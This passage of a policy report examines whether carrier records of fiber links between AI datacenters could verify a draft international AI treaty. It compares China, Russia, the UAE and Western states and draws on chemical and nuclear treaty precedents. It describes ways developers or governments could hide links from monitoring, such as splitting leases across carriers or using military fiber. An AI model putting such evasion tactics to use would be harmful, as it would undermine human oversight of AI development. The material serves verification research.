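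Military networks are even harder to learn about, which makes them an obvious place for a government to hide a link between AI sites. An ordinary telecom inspector would have no access to them, and civilian data rules don't cover them. The *List of 23 Communications Industry Standards* (23项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表, 2025) includes a standard on protecting telecom data that explicitly excludes data involving the military, government affairs or state secrets.

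Research networks are more visible. In November 2023, Tsinghua University opened a 1.2 Tbps backbone made of three 400 Gbps channels on one fiber, according to *400G全光骨干网拉开商用序幕* (Zhang, 2023), an article on the start of commercial 400G networks. That is less than 3 percent of the capacity Epoch AI assumes for a modern fiber pair, but the university could add channels.

In the public network, the last stretch of fiber to a building may also belong to someone other than the four carriers, because MIIT (2014) began letting private companies in pilot areas build the local lines that bring broadband to customers. These companies do not build long-distance routes.

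### What an outsider can read

China publishes many statistics about its networks, but almost all are national totals. In its statistical bulletin for 2025, MIIT's monitoring bureau (2025年我国电信业务总量同比增长9.1%, 2026) reports 74.99 million km of optical cable. Only 1.143 million km of this, or 1.5 percent, is long-distance cable. Another 30.06 million km connects facilities within local networks, and the rest runs to customers. Carriers and others added 2.113 million km of cable of all kinds in 2025.

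These figures measure the length of cable and omit the number of fiber strands inside it. The bulletin does not break down the totals by carrier, as Kraushaar's survey of US carriers does, or by province. It counts 938,000 datacenter racks that the three largest carriers rent out, but not the connections between them. A new 1,000 km cable between two AI campuses would increase the long-distance total by less than 0.1%.

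China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom are also listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, and like Lumen they give investors totals for spending and revenue instead of a list of links. China Broadnet itself is not listed.

Equipment tenders are a better source than either, and they were not available in the American cases. Chinese carriers buy much of their equipment through public tenders, so outsiders can learn what equipment a carrier plans to attach to its fiber, and that equipment determines lit capacity. In October 2023, China Mobile invited bids for about 3.63 billion yuan (around $500 million) of 400G equipment for its backbone between provinces. Zhang describes this as the first bulk purchase of its kind by a carrier, and expects each fiber to carry four times as much as with the 100G systems carriers had been installing since 2013.

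However, a tender covers a whole network and shows what a carrier plans to buy. It does not by itself establish when the equipment went into service on a particular route, and it would not include terminals that a cloud company bought for leased dark fiber.

### Computing hubs and the channels between them

The government also promotes links between datacenters. Its "East Data, West Computing" program, which began in 2022, designated eight national computing hubs. Four are near the large cities of the east and southwest, and four are in Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou, where power is cheaper. By the end of June 2026, China had built more than 70 transmission channels connecting the hubs and other key regions, according to MIIT information cited in *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (Xiong, 2026).

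Eight hubs can form only 28 pairs, so at least 42 of the channels must lead elsewhere or connect the same two hubs as another channel. The announced total does not show which. "Channel" is also a loose term that could mean a new cable, a few wavelengths in an existing one, or a guaranteed connection across several cables.

Datacenters connected by a channel between hubs do not necessarily train a model together. A report on the program by the state broadcaster (CCTV News, 算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长, 2026) describes data from Chongqing traveling 2,000 km to Xinjiang, where datacenters running on wind and solar power train large models and send back the results. This transfer of training data to a single place can take hours without slowing the chips, whereas joint training needs an exchange every few seconds. Xinjiang is not one of the eight hubs, so a map of the hubs alone would not show this route.

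The ministry's 2025 plan for connecting computing centers comes closer to joint training, because it supports training a single model on clusters with different kinds of chips, for models with up to 10 trillion parameters. MIIT (2025) sent the plan to provincial regulators and the carriers. An explanation by the ministry's communications bureau (提升我国公共算力使用效率和服务水平, 2025) gives two deadlines. By 2026, China was to have common standards and identifiers for public computing power, along with platforms that pool the identifiers and connect the leading providers' resources. By 2028, it should have connected most public computing power in a standard way.

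Ten trillion parameters at 16 bits each amount to 160 terabits. A fiber pair carrying 32 Tbps, the rate Huawei advertises for a national backbone, would take 5 seconds to send them once, and ten pairs would take half a second. But the plan does not state that the mixed clusters will be at different sites. US export controls limit Chinese developers' supply of Nvidia chips, so they have to combine several makes of chip even within one building.

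The identifiers could eventually be more useful to an inspector than the fiber targets. If every cluster has a standard identifier and a platform assigns work to it, the platform's operator has a record of which clusters accept outside jobs. The plan covers public computing power, which customers can rent, so a developer's private cluster may never get an identifier.

China plans to add many more links. The *15th Five-Year Plan for the Information and Communications Industry* (信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划, 2026) calls for direct fiber links at 400 Gbps per wavelength and above, interconnection centers at the hubs, and clusters of 100,000 chips or more. It projects that China's AI computing capacity will grow sixfold between 2025 and 2030. The plan specifies technologies and national targets but no routes.

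The Chinese government collects more than it publishes. In April 2025, three central agencies ordered a national survey of computing facilities. Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2025) told carriers, cloud companies and datacenter operators to report their chips, racks, computing capacity and investment, including for sites they had not yet built. It issued the notice on April 17 and set a deadline of April 22, whereas the FCC took more than two years after ordering its census of dedicated lines to receive the data.

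The Shanghai notice does not list links between sites, and it forbids the companies to disclose the survey data to any organization or individual. Still, the survey shows that the state can quickly find out where the chips are, and the state also controls the carriers that should know how the buildings are connected. Combining the two kinds of information would be an administrative task for the Chinese government, but no one else can currently do it.

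### The link between Beijing and Inner Mongolia

In March 2024, China Mobile put the first link of its 400G backbone into service, between Beijing and Inner Mongolia. ZTE supplied equipment and published an announcement with more technical detail than most. Huawei publicized its part in the project in Total Telecom's *Huawei helps China Mobile build world's largest 400G all-optical premium transmission*, so the backbone has at least two suppliers.

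ZTE's announcement gives the range of light frequencies the system uses but not its total capacity. Huawei's brochure *Full Series 400G/800G Solutions* (全系列400G/800G解决方案) describes a national backbone, apparently China Mobile's, that connects all eight hubs. Each line carries 80 wavelengths of 400 Gbps, for a total of 32 Tbps, presumably per fiber pair. Both suppliers describe systems with the same 12 terahertz of spectrum, so the Beijing link probably has the same design.

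| Detail of the link | What these public sources give |
|---|---|
| Carrier | China Mobile |
| Endpoints | Beijing and Inner Mongolia, without addresses |
| Start of service | March 2024 |
| Data rate per wavelength | 400 Gbps |
| Design capacity per fiber pair | Probably 32 Tbps, inferred from Huawei's brochure |
| Delay | Under 20 milliseconds between hubs, for the network as a whole |
| Cost | About 3.63 billion yuan for a backbone tender that may include this link |
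| Route | Missing |
| Number of fiber pairs | Missing |
| Wavelengths in use | Missing |
| Connected datacenters and customers | Missing |

"Inner Mongolia" is a vague endpoint because the region stretches some 2,400 km from east to west. The most likely destination is Horinger, near the regional capital, where the hub has its main cluster. The 20-millisecond delay does not narrow down the location, because light covers 4,000 km of ordinary fiber in that time, enough to connect nearly any two hubs in the country. If the figure refers to a round trip, the limit is still 2,000 km.

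The missing strand count matters most. Epoch AI's giant training run at half speed would need about 230 Tbps between neighboring sites. The Beijing link would have a seventh of that with one fiber pair and enough with eight. China Mobile announced the link as a national achievement, with press conferences and suppliers competing for credit, but an outsider still can't tell whether it has closer to one pair or eight.

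Recent Chinese announcements also describe technologies that would make such estimates harder. In June 2026, China Mobile and its partners opened a 35 km link between computing facilities in Qingdao. *Chinese team builds first commercial ‘3-lane highway’ in optical fibre* (Kong, 2026) reports that one fiber there carries more than five times as much as a conventional fiber, while each core (the part of the glass that carries light) carries only about 50% more. The fiber must therefore have several cores, probably at least four. An inspector who counted fibers and assumed one core in each would greatly underestimate the maximum capacity.

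In a November 2026 trial, engineers sent 64 Tbps in each direction through 1,007 km of hollow-core fiber, in which light travels mostly through air. The signal took 3.43 milliseconds, according to People's Daily Online (千公里空芯光纤单程信号传输仅需3.43毫秒, 2026), compared with about 5 in ordinary glass fiber. If two sites could be linked by hollow-core fiber, the delay between them therefore gives a looser upper limit on their distance. For example, the delay that WhiteFiber guarantees would allow its two buildings to be about 130 km apart over hollow-core fiber, instead of 90 km over ordinary fiber.

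### Secrecy and data-security law

Several Chinese laws restrict what carriers and researchers can add to these announcements. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China revised in 2024, covers defense, the economy and technology. Government agencies decide what is secret using detailed lists that are largely unpublished, so an outsider often cannot tell in advance whether a fiber map is secret. The revision also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if an agency leaked them.

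The Data Security Law of 2021 covers a wider range of information and creates a class of "important data" whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. Companies need a security assessment before they send such data abroad. The law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. The five-year plan promises a national standard for identifying important data in telecoms. A detailed map of the national backbone would be an obvious candidate for important data, but the list of cities on a carrier's website would not.

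Two other laws make it risky to reconstruct what the carriers withhold. The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, covers state secrets and other documents and data related to national security and interests. China has also long restricted what public maps can show, and its 2009 rules listed major communications facilities among the civilian sites that mapmakers should leave out. If a team working for a foreign institution repeated the InterTubes search of council papers, leases and court records in China, it could not be sure that collecting these public documents was legal.

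Stock exchange rules do not override these restrictions. Since 2023, Chinese companies that list abroad have needed approval to share documents containing state secrets or government agencies' work secrets with accountants, banks or foreign regulators.

The United States also withholds similar information, but more narrowly, as the FCC did with the exact routes in its census. An American researcher can still publish a fiber map based on other sources, which a Chinese researcher might be prosecuted for doing.

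### Ownership and monopoly in Europe

China combines state ownership of carriers with tight limits on who may build networks, so the effects of those limits are easily mistaken for effects of ownership. The example of Deutsche Telekom helps to separate the two. The German government and its development bank own a little over a quarter of the company, which was a state monopoly until the 1990s. It now competes with Vodafone, regional carriers, and specialists such as GasLINE, which sells dark fiber along gas pipelines. If an AI developer connected Frankfurt and Berlin over GasLINE's fiber, Deutsche Telekom might have no record of the link.

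A larger state share in a carrier would not make its records cover other companies' networks. The Norwegian government owns just over half of Telenor, which is more than China requires the state to own of a basic carrier. But other companies are free to build fiber in Norway and do, and Telenor's files cover only its own network.

A monopoly can also be private. For much of the twentieth century, AT&T was owned by ordinary shareholders and carried almost all long-distance traffic in the United States, so its records of commercial long-distance lines must have been nearly complete. How complete a carrier's records are depends on whether the law and the market allow customers to choose another carrier.

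China's central government appoints the heads of its state-owned carriers, regulates them, and sets national targets for the AI industry they serve. The German government has less control over Deutsche Telekom. It can influence the company through its shares, but most shareholders are private, and the telecom regulator is a separate agency that often rules against the company. Deutsche Telekom's rivals also know a good deal about its routes.

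### Russia's reporting duty

Russia has a large state-controlled carrier, Rostelecom, but no monopoly. MTS and MegaFon have national fiber networks, and so does TransTeleCom, which belongs to the state railway company. The government therefore could not get complete information about the country's networks from Rostelecom alone, and in 2019 it passed a law that requires others to report.

Russia's "sovereign internet" law is meant to let the state keep the country's internet running, and control it, if connections to other countries fail. It applies to telecom operators and to companies that run networks for their own operations if those networks have an autonomous system number, an identifier that lets a network exchange routing information with others. Owners with such a number must give the regulator, Roskomnadzor, information about their network's addresses, routing and infrastructure.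 Anyone who owns a line that crosses the national border must also report the line and the equipment connected to it.

Unlike Australian or European law, this law can cover a company that sells no telecom service. A large Russian cloud or AI company would almost certainly have an autonomous system number. But two datacenters can exchange gradients over a private fiber without one, and a company could place the link in a subsidiary that has no connection to the public internet. The clearest duty to report individual lines applies to lines that cross the border, so a domestic link between Moscow and Siberia might appear only in a general description of its owner's infrastructure. Roskomnadzor does not publish these reports.

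### Two carriers and a very large campus in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has two main carriers, e& (formerly Etisalat) and du. A federal investment fund owns 60 percent of e&, and funds linked to the country's governments own most of du. As in China, a company needs a license to run a public network, and few have one. The country is small, with most of its people and datacenters along the coast between Abu Dhabi and Dubai, so the two carriers should have records of nearly all the commercial fiber between sites.

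These records may matter less than their completeness suggests. In May 2025, the Emirati and US governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, half the power of Epoch AI's network of 23 American sites. Its operator could train very large models there without a long-distance link, and a cap on the size of a single site would apply directly to the campus. Carriers' records would become important if a training run spanned this campus and another, in the Emirates or abroad.

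The Emirati state has ties to both sides of such a contract. The campus's developer is G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. If G42 leased fiber from the state-owned carrier e&, people answerable to the same leadership would hold both copies of the contract. However, the plans give OpenAI and Oracle a role in running part of the campus, and those companies would have their own records of any circuits they used, which could provide an independent check on e&'s records.

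### Whether state ownership makes records complete but hard to believe

China, and probably the Emirates, have better carrier records than liberalized countries because few companies there are allowed to sell fiber, though some people assume a rival would have less reason to trust those records. Norway, Germany and Russia also have state-owned carriers, but their records are not better. Even in China, the records cover only commercial links. The railways, the power grid and the military are also part of the state, so the government already has several networks it could use without involving a commercial carrier. A private American developer that wanted to avoid the carriers would have to dig its own trench or find someone with spare fiber.

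No one has tested the second half by comparing a Chinese carrier's internal records with the fiber in the ground. The published totals are at least consistent. Huanqiu's *算得快更要用得好*, an article on China's computing network, puts the country's AI computing capacity at 788 EFLOPS (quintillions of calculations per second) in June 2025. Xiong reports 2,185 a year later, a rise of 177 percent, and the five-year plan's figure of 1,590 for the end of 2025 falls between them. But all three figures appear to come from the same ministry, so their consistency shows little more than careful bookkeeping.

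Privately owned carriers' records can also be inaccurate. Qwest backdated contracts, and AT&T once overstated its route miles by almost a quarter by mistake. Private ownership also doesn't make a carrier independent of its government. Reporters used documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 to describe AT&T's extensive cooperation with the National Security Agency, so a Chinese inspector would have grounds to doubt an American carrier's files as well.

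State ownership mainly reduces the number of people who would have to take part in a deception. To remove a link from China's commercial records, the government might need to instruct only one carrier, whose management it appoints, and one regulator. If the developer and the equipment supplier were also Chinese, it is possible that no foreign company would ever have had a copy of the contract. The US government could fairly easily hide a link on a military network, but to alter commercial records it would have to persuade a carrier with private shareholders, the carrier's auditors and a customer, any of which might object or sue.

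The FCC revoked the licenses of China Telecom's and China Unicom's American subsidiaries, reasoning that the Chinese government could compel the companies to do what it wanted. The US government is therefore unlikely to accept these carriers' word about networks in China. It would want evidence that the carriers could not produce on their own, such as measurements on the fiber or records from a foreign supplier.

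## Whether a treaty could require carriers to disclose

Governments have no general right to see each other's carrier records. A treaty could create one by requiring each member to collect data on the links between AI datacenters and send it to an international body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty with a bandwidth test, would need only small changes to do this, because some of its rules already depend on which chips are connected.

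### The 25-gigabit test

The draft requires governments to declare and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they are networked to work on a task together, or if the total bandwidth between their host machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s.

A single 100 Gbit/s wavelength provides four times the draft's bandwidth threshold of 25 Gbit/s. Suppose a company keeps one server with eight H100s in each of three cities. No server has enough chips to exceed the limit by itself, but the three together hold 24. If 100 Gbit/s wavelengths join the servers, the government must declare them as a cluster. Three 10 Gbit/s circuits would have the same effect because the draft adds up the bandwidth between all the hosts. The drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet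 connections outside datacenters, so hobbyists would not exceed it by accident.

A threshold as low as 25 Gbit/s makes carrier records more useful. Zayo may not know how much data WhiteFiber sends over its 12 strands in Georgia, but a company has little reason to lease 83 km of dark fiber to send less than the threshold. With the equipment that Epoch AI assumes, one fiber pair can carry about 2,000 times that. An inspector applying the test would therefore need the endpoints and the customer's name more than the exact capacity.

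Some joint training could stay below the threshold. Google DeepMind's training experiment across four US regions, for example, needed only 2–5 Gbps. The draft would still count the chips in that experiment as one cluster because they were working on a task together, but a carrier's records cannot show what the chips at either end of a link are doing.

The draft treaty requires governments to declare large datacenters whether or not they are connected, and it limits the total computation in a training run however many sites share it. Inspectors therefore need to know which sites have links that would let them share a run. Each government has 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, including the location, type and number of chips and their "associated interconnects", and must update it at least every 90 days. The draft does not define interconnects. A government could take the word to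 mean only the cables inside a building, so negotiators would have to specify that it includes the fiber leaving the site. Inspectors also get access to "relevant facilities, transport hubs, and records" while owners move chips into monitored buildings, but neither this provision nor the register requirement mentions carriers.

### How current proposals would find hidden sites

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for AI agreements and groups similar policies into categories. For finding hidden computing capacity, it lists satellites, aircraft, power monitoring, geophysical sensors, cyber and signals intelligence, whistleblowers, human intelligence, and monitoring of researchers' employment. It has no category for carrier records, though the grouping means an individual proposal could still mention them.

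*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), one of the eight proposals, includes two ideas that would cover carriers without naming them. It suggests that documents from datacenter suppliers could help reveal hidden sites, and that auditors could check whether an organization's cash flows add up. Carriers supply datacenters, so their leases and invoices would be relevant to both. The paper treats this kind of evidence as supplementary because a determined state could get around it, and puts more weight on monitoring devices, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.

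The draft agreement's appendix lists 11 methods for locating chips, from sales records to undercover operations, none of which uses fiber records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that large computing providers report their datacenters' locations to domestic regulators, but it does not recommend reporting the links between them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) classifies 12 methods partly by whether they need authorization from the suspected party. Carrier records do well by that measure, because a regulator can question the carrier without asking the AI developer.

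The records could help most with sites too small to find by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can detect most sites with at least 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts, but detection becomes much harder below that size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 20 datacenters, each with 5,000 H100s, training together as one. Each would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. None would stand out, but connecting all 20 in a ring would take 20 links, and each link might be documented in a lease or an invoice.

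Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, and warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may be more restrictive. These are the main problems for carrier records, since carriers already have much of the data.

### From the treaty to the carrier

A treaty binds the states that join it, and carriers such as Zayo cannot join. Each state therefore needs a law requiring its carriers to report to a national agency. The agency checks and combines the reports, and the government submits the result to the treaty body as its own declaration. If the declaration is false, other members can hold the state responsible even if a carrier misled it.

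In the United States, Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new law. The FCC's existing data-collection powers serve telecom regulation and may not reach companies that sell no telecom service. The law would have to name an agency to collect the data, specify who must report, set penalties, and let the government share confidential reports with an international body. Congress has passed two laws of this kind, one for chemical weapons and one for nuclear safeguards.

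### Declarations by the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but not the many ingredients that also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is both an ink solvent and a precursor of mustard gas. Each member must declare the plants that handle more than a set amount of such chemicals. The threshold is one tonne a year for most chemicals on the second of the treaty's three lists, including thiodiglycol.

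A declaration for one of these plants lists the owner, the address down to the building, the plant's production capacity, and the quantities it made, processed or used. Members report each year on their plants' past activity and the activity expected in the coming year. A fiber declaration could follow this format closely, because a cable's potential and lit capacity are similar to a plant's capacity and output. The duty to declare also covers a company that makes a chemical only for its own use. Under the same principle, a developer would have to report a private cable between its own datacenters.

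The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex requires the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections, to request only the minimum information it needs. States can designate what they submit as confidential. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, and a special commission handles disputes between a state and the OPCW over leaks. However, other member states can obtain much of the declared data, and the annex exempts the OPCW from liability if its staff break the confidentiality rules.

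The US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 added protections for companies. It exempts confidential business information from public records requests and lets companies sue the US government if international inspectors' actions take their property without compensation. The Commerce Department collects the companies' reports. The original civil penalty for a record-keeping violation was at most $5,000, which is too small to deter an AI developer, although a knowing violation can also bring up to a year in prison.

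The American chemical industry's main association supported the convention and helped design its reporting rules. Carriers may be less willing. In Australia, all four carriers that responded to the 2019 plan for dark fiber reporting opposed it, and US cable companies fought the FCC's request for maps. Chemical companies also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since the convention restricts trade with countries outside it. The draft agreement would restrict sales of AI chips to countries that do not join. That would give AI developers a reason to support it, but little reason to companies that sell only fiber.

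### Article 2 of the nuclear protocol

The second precedent comes from nuclear inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside the facilities it declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1997 the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can adopt to give the agency more information and access. Article 2 lists what the state must declare.

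Besides uranium and plutonium, the list covers every building on a nuclear site, mines, research, and factories that make certain equipment, such as rotor tubes for centrifuges. A workshop may have to report the scale of its rotor production even if it has never handled nuclear material. A carrier is in a similar position, since it may own no AI chips but supplies something that a large cluster of separate sites needs.

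Article 2 also requires a state to declare fuel-cycle research that it funds, authorizes or controls, even if the research involves no nuclear material. For certain sensitive research outside its control, such as private work on enrichment, the state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to provide information. A similar rule for fiber would put a stricter duty on China for China Mobile's network than on the United States for Zayo's.

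States report exports of listed equipment every quarter, including the quantity, destination and date. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm what the exporter declared. An AI treaty could use the same procedure for a fiber lease, with the lessee confirming what the lessor reported.

The United States accepted the protocol with an exception for activities of direct national security significance. If an AI agreement copied that exception, a government could lawfully leave out links on military networks. The draft agreement has no such exception, though it allows less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites.

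Both precedents took a long time to reach American companies. The United States ratified the chemical treaty in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued its reporting rules at the end of 1999. The government delivered its industry declarations in 2000, about three years late. The United States signed its nuclear protocol in 1998, but the protocol took effect only in 2009, after Congress passed another implementing law in 2006. The draft AI agreement's 120 days would be realistic only if governments passed the laws and tested the forms before the treaty took effect.

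### Confidentiality rules

Section 222 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 222) restricts how American carriers disclose the "quantity, technical configuration, type, destination, location, and amount of use" of a customer's service. These categories include almost everything an inspector would ask about a link. But the restriction begins with "except as required by law", so a law implementing the treaty could require disclosure without amending the section. The FCC's census of dedicated lines also relied on legal compulsion.

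Section 222 may not cover a dark fiber lease if the carrier provides the strands under a privately negotiated contract rather than as a telecommunications service. The customer would then depend on a confidentiality clause in that contract. Such clauses often allow disclosures that the law requires, and a statute can generally override those that don't.

Disclosure could also expose trade secrets, because a list of new links could reveal where an AI developer plans to expand or what a carrier can offer. A federal criminal law forbids US officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authorization, which the treaty's implementing law could provide. The Constitution may also require compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might have to pay a pesticide company for disclosing data that the government had promised to keep secret. It would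 not owe compensation for data that the company submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. The implementing law should therefore specify, before companies have to file, who will see their data. Negotiators can also leave prices out of the required filings, since prices have little bearing on whether two sites can train a model together.

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), part of world trade law, does not prevent a state from promising carriers' confidential information under another treaty. Under Article III *bis*, GATS does not require members to supply confidential information if disclosure would harm a company's legitimate commercial interests, but this limits only what trade partners can demand under GATS. A state could still violate its trade commitments if it imposed the reporting duty only on foreign carriers, so the duty should apply to domestic carriers too.

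Article 37 of the ITU Constitution obliges members to protect the secrecy of international correspondence. It ordinarily concerns the messages people send, not the number of optical fibers between two buildings. Even for messages, the article lets governments pass correspondence to the competent authorities for "the execution of international conventions to which they are parties," and an AI treaty would be such a convention. Device readings or traffic samples would come closer to correspondence than a declaration would, but this exception could cover them too.

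Chinese secrecy law is also less of an obstacle to the government than to a researcher, because the officials who restrict the data can approve its release. China would probably agree to this only if it received equivalent data about American links.

### Sharing data with a rival

Security is a more serious objection, because the declarations would go to governments that might one day want to cut the cables. The draft agreement includes protections for commercial and state secrets, but it also requires the treaty body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Its confidentiality rules would keep a carrier's data from competitors and the public but not from the other country's intelligence agencies. The draft also allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or attack AI hardware that another state uses in violation of the agreement, and a list of connections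 between datacenters could help them plan such an attack.

Rival states have exchanged comparably dangerous information before. The draft cites START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union shared the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement, accepting that this would show the other side where to aim. Large AI datacenters are also much easier to locate than missile sites were, and the draft would put their locations in the register anyway.

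Fiber routes are more sensitive than datacenter locations, because a saboteur could cut a cable at an unguarded point between sites. A declaration could leave out the route, since an inspector does not need it to establish that two sites are connected. The national agency could keep maps for inspectors to examine in a secure enclave like the one the FCC used. Some security risk would remain, since even the number of fiber pairs suggests which links matter most to a developer.

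### Fiber that no carrier runs

A duty that applies only to carriers would miss a developer's own cable. The chemical treaty solves this problem by placing the duty on the site. Under the same approach, every AI datacenter above a certain size would report all the fiber that enters it, whoever owns the fiber, and carriers would separately report the fiber they supply to those sites. A private cable would appear only in the reports from the two datacenters it connects.

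Inspectors could check these reports where the cables enter the building. Baker and colleagues describe a practice called design information verification, in which nuclear inspectors compare a building with its plans, including during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes. A similar inspection of a datacenter could look for undeclared ducts. Inspectors would be less likely to find one at an existing site, where the owner may already have covered it with concrete.

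*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to monitor all traffic crossing a datacenter's boundary. The device removes places in the data where an operator could hide messages, changes packet timing so that it cannot carry a signal, and computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the data. An inspector can later challenge the operator to explain the traffic behind a given hash. The paper estimates that equipment already on sale could do this for clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

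The device would work equally well on leased and private fiber, and could provide evidence of how the operator uses a link. But it has to be installed on every fiber that leaves the building. Inspectors would still need a complete list of the fibers and a physical search for any that bypass the device, so the fiber declaration would remain useful even if the device worked perfectly.

### A declaration for one imaginary link

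The table shows what a government might declare for one leased link, using imaginary companies and sites. No single case shows that a regulator can collect all five fields for dark fiber, but there is some evidence for each one.

| Field | Sample entry | Evidence that someone can collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | AI datacenters 12 and 31 in the national register, with street addresses | The FCC's census collected the addresses of connected buildings, including those with unlit fiber |
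| Fiber pairs | 8, including spares | Zayo's lease to WhiteFiber covers 12 strands, and Qwest's sale to WorldCom covered 24 |
| Lit capacity | 48 Tbps in each direction | The FCC collected the bandwidth of lit circuits, and Internet2 reported the capacity of its AI link |
| User | Northfield AI, which leases the fiber from Lakeland Fiber | The FCC's census required sellers to identify the customer for each circuit |
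| Date | Lease began June 1, 2026; capacity as of March 31, 2027 | Australian carriers file maps of their networks as they stand on January 31 each year |

The evidence for fiber pairs is the weakest, because the examples come from a company's publicity and a tax case, not from a regulator. But they show that contracts record the number of pairs, so a regulator would be asking for a figure both parties already have.

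Three of the eight pairs in the example carry 40 wavelengths each, at 400 Gbps per wavelength:

lit capacity = 3 × 40 × 400 Gbps = 48 Tbps

With the equipment Epoch AI assumes, all eight pairs could carry about 410 Tbps. Epoch AI's giant training run would need 230 Tbps at half speed, so this link could support the run after an upgrade but not today. The declaration must therefore include both the fiber count and the lit capacity.

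Updates every 90 days might miss a short training run on a newly upgraded link. The draft agreement requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and negotiators could require the same before a company attaches new optical equipment. They would also have to define the units. A company that adds both directions together would report 96 Tbps for this link, and one that excludes spare strands might report three pairs. Either report could look like a violation even if the link had not changed.

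The form also has to cover the right links. If carriers report only on buildings in the national register, their reports might expose a hidden datacenter connected to a declared one, because the far end of the link would be at an address missing from the register. The reports would never include a link between two hidden datacenters. To find such links, a government could require carriers to report all dark fiber leases and high-capacity circuits between private buildings, but this would also cover connections used by many banks, hospitals and ordinary businesses. It would also bring back some of the burden of the FCC's census, with its 4,000 respondents.

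### Matching the records from both ends

For the imaginary link, Northfield, Lakeland and the operators of the two datacenters could each file a report, and the national agency would compare the reports. If Lakeland reports eight pairs and Northfield reports three, the agency has a specific discrepancy to investigate. The FCC originally planned the same kind of comparison for its census.

Equipment suppliers could fill the gap in the carrier's knowledge. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests monitoring purchases of equipment for building and operating datacenters as a way to find undeclared ones. Optical terminals would suit this, because their sales records show the maximum data rate a customer can light, even when the carrier leases the customer only dark fiber. The supplier may not know which route the customer uses the terminals on, but an AI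 developer with enough terminals for 400 Tbps should be able to account for more than 48 Tbps of that capacity.

A developer could keep the whole link out of any one carrier's records by dividing it into sections. It might lease fiber from one carrier between the first datacenter and an interconnection building, and from a second carrier for the rest of the route. Each carrier would then report only a link to a building full of other companies' equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar tactic with chips, in which a developer divides a training run among cloud providers so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. That tactic is hard to detect unless the providers share information. For fiber, the developer could report the entire path under one reference number, and each carrier could include that number when it reports its own section. The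 agency would then have to look for sections without a number, because a developer hiding a link would not request one.

Discrepancies will often have innocent causes. Under the chemical treaty, exporting and importing states both report trade in listed chemicals, and their figures often disagree because countries apply different rules about what to count. The OPCW asks the two governments to reconcile them. Parties to an AI agreement would need similar patience, especially in the first years, when carriers would be entering decades of old leases and some would find errors in their own records.

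International inspectors probably could not compare every contract. The draft agreement proposes spot checks on chip sales, and the same method could work for fiber leases. If each false entry is equally likely to be in the sample, the chance of missing all of them is approximately:

chance of missing all = (1 − share checked)^(number of false entries)

If inspectors check 10 percent of the leases and 20 are false, they have about a 12 percent chance of missing all 20. If only one is false, they have a 90 percent chance of missing it. Spot checks are therefore much better at exposing widespread falsification than at finding a single hidden link. Inspectors should draw the sample from the carriers' own contracts and invoices, because a sample of the government's declarations cannot include a link that the government left out.

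### When the state owns the carrier

All these comparisons work best when the record keepers have different interests. The Chinese government controls China Mobile, so the carrier's report of a link would add little independent support to the government's declaration. That control also means the government could not plausibly blame the carrier for withholding information, which would help members decide who is responsible for a false declaration.

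Matching two state-owned carriers' records has the same weakness. If a link crosses the networks of China Mobile and China Telecom, comparing their records should catch clerical errors, but the government could tell both companies to omit the link. A private AI developer at one end would help somewhat, though it would also be subject to Chinese law. The comparison is most valuable when some of the evidence is outside the country. Another government could confirm its end of a cross-border link, and a foreign customer or supplier could confirm part of a domestic one.

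A declaration can be useful even when nobody trusts the state that made it, because it commits the state to claims that others can check. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once. Samples from its facilities indicated that it had done so several times, and the contradiction gave the agency a specific reason to demand access to more sites. Similarly, if a government declared three lit fiber pairs on a link between AI datacenters and an inspector found a fourth, the inspector would have a specific discrepancy to ask about.

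People who work on a link could provide other evidence. The draft agreement protects whistleblowers at contractors and suppliers as well as at AI developers. It cancels confidentiality clauses that would stop them from reporting violations and requires members to offer them asylum. These protections would cover a China Mobile technician who spliced an undeclared cable. Baker and colleagues caution that a state can reduce the risk of whistleblowing by using a small, carefully vetted group, and a military network already has such people to maintain its fiber.
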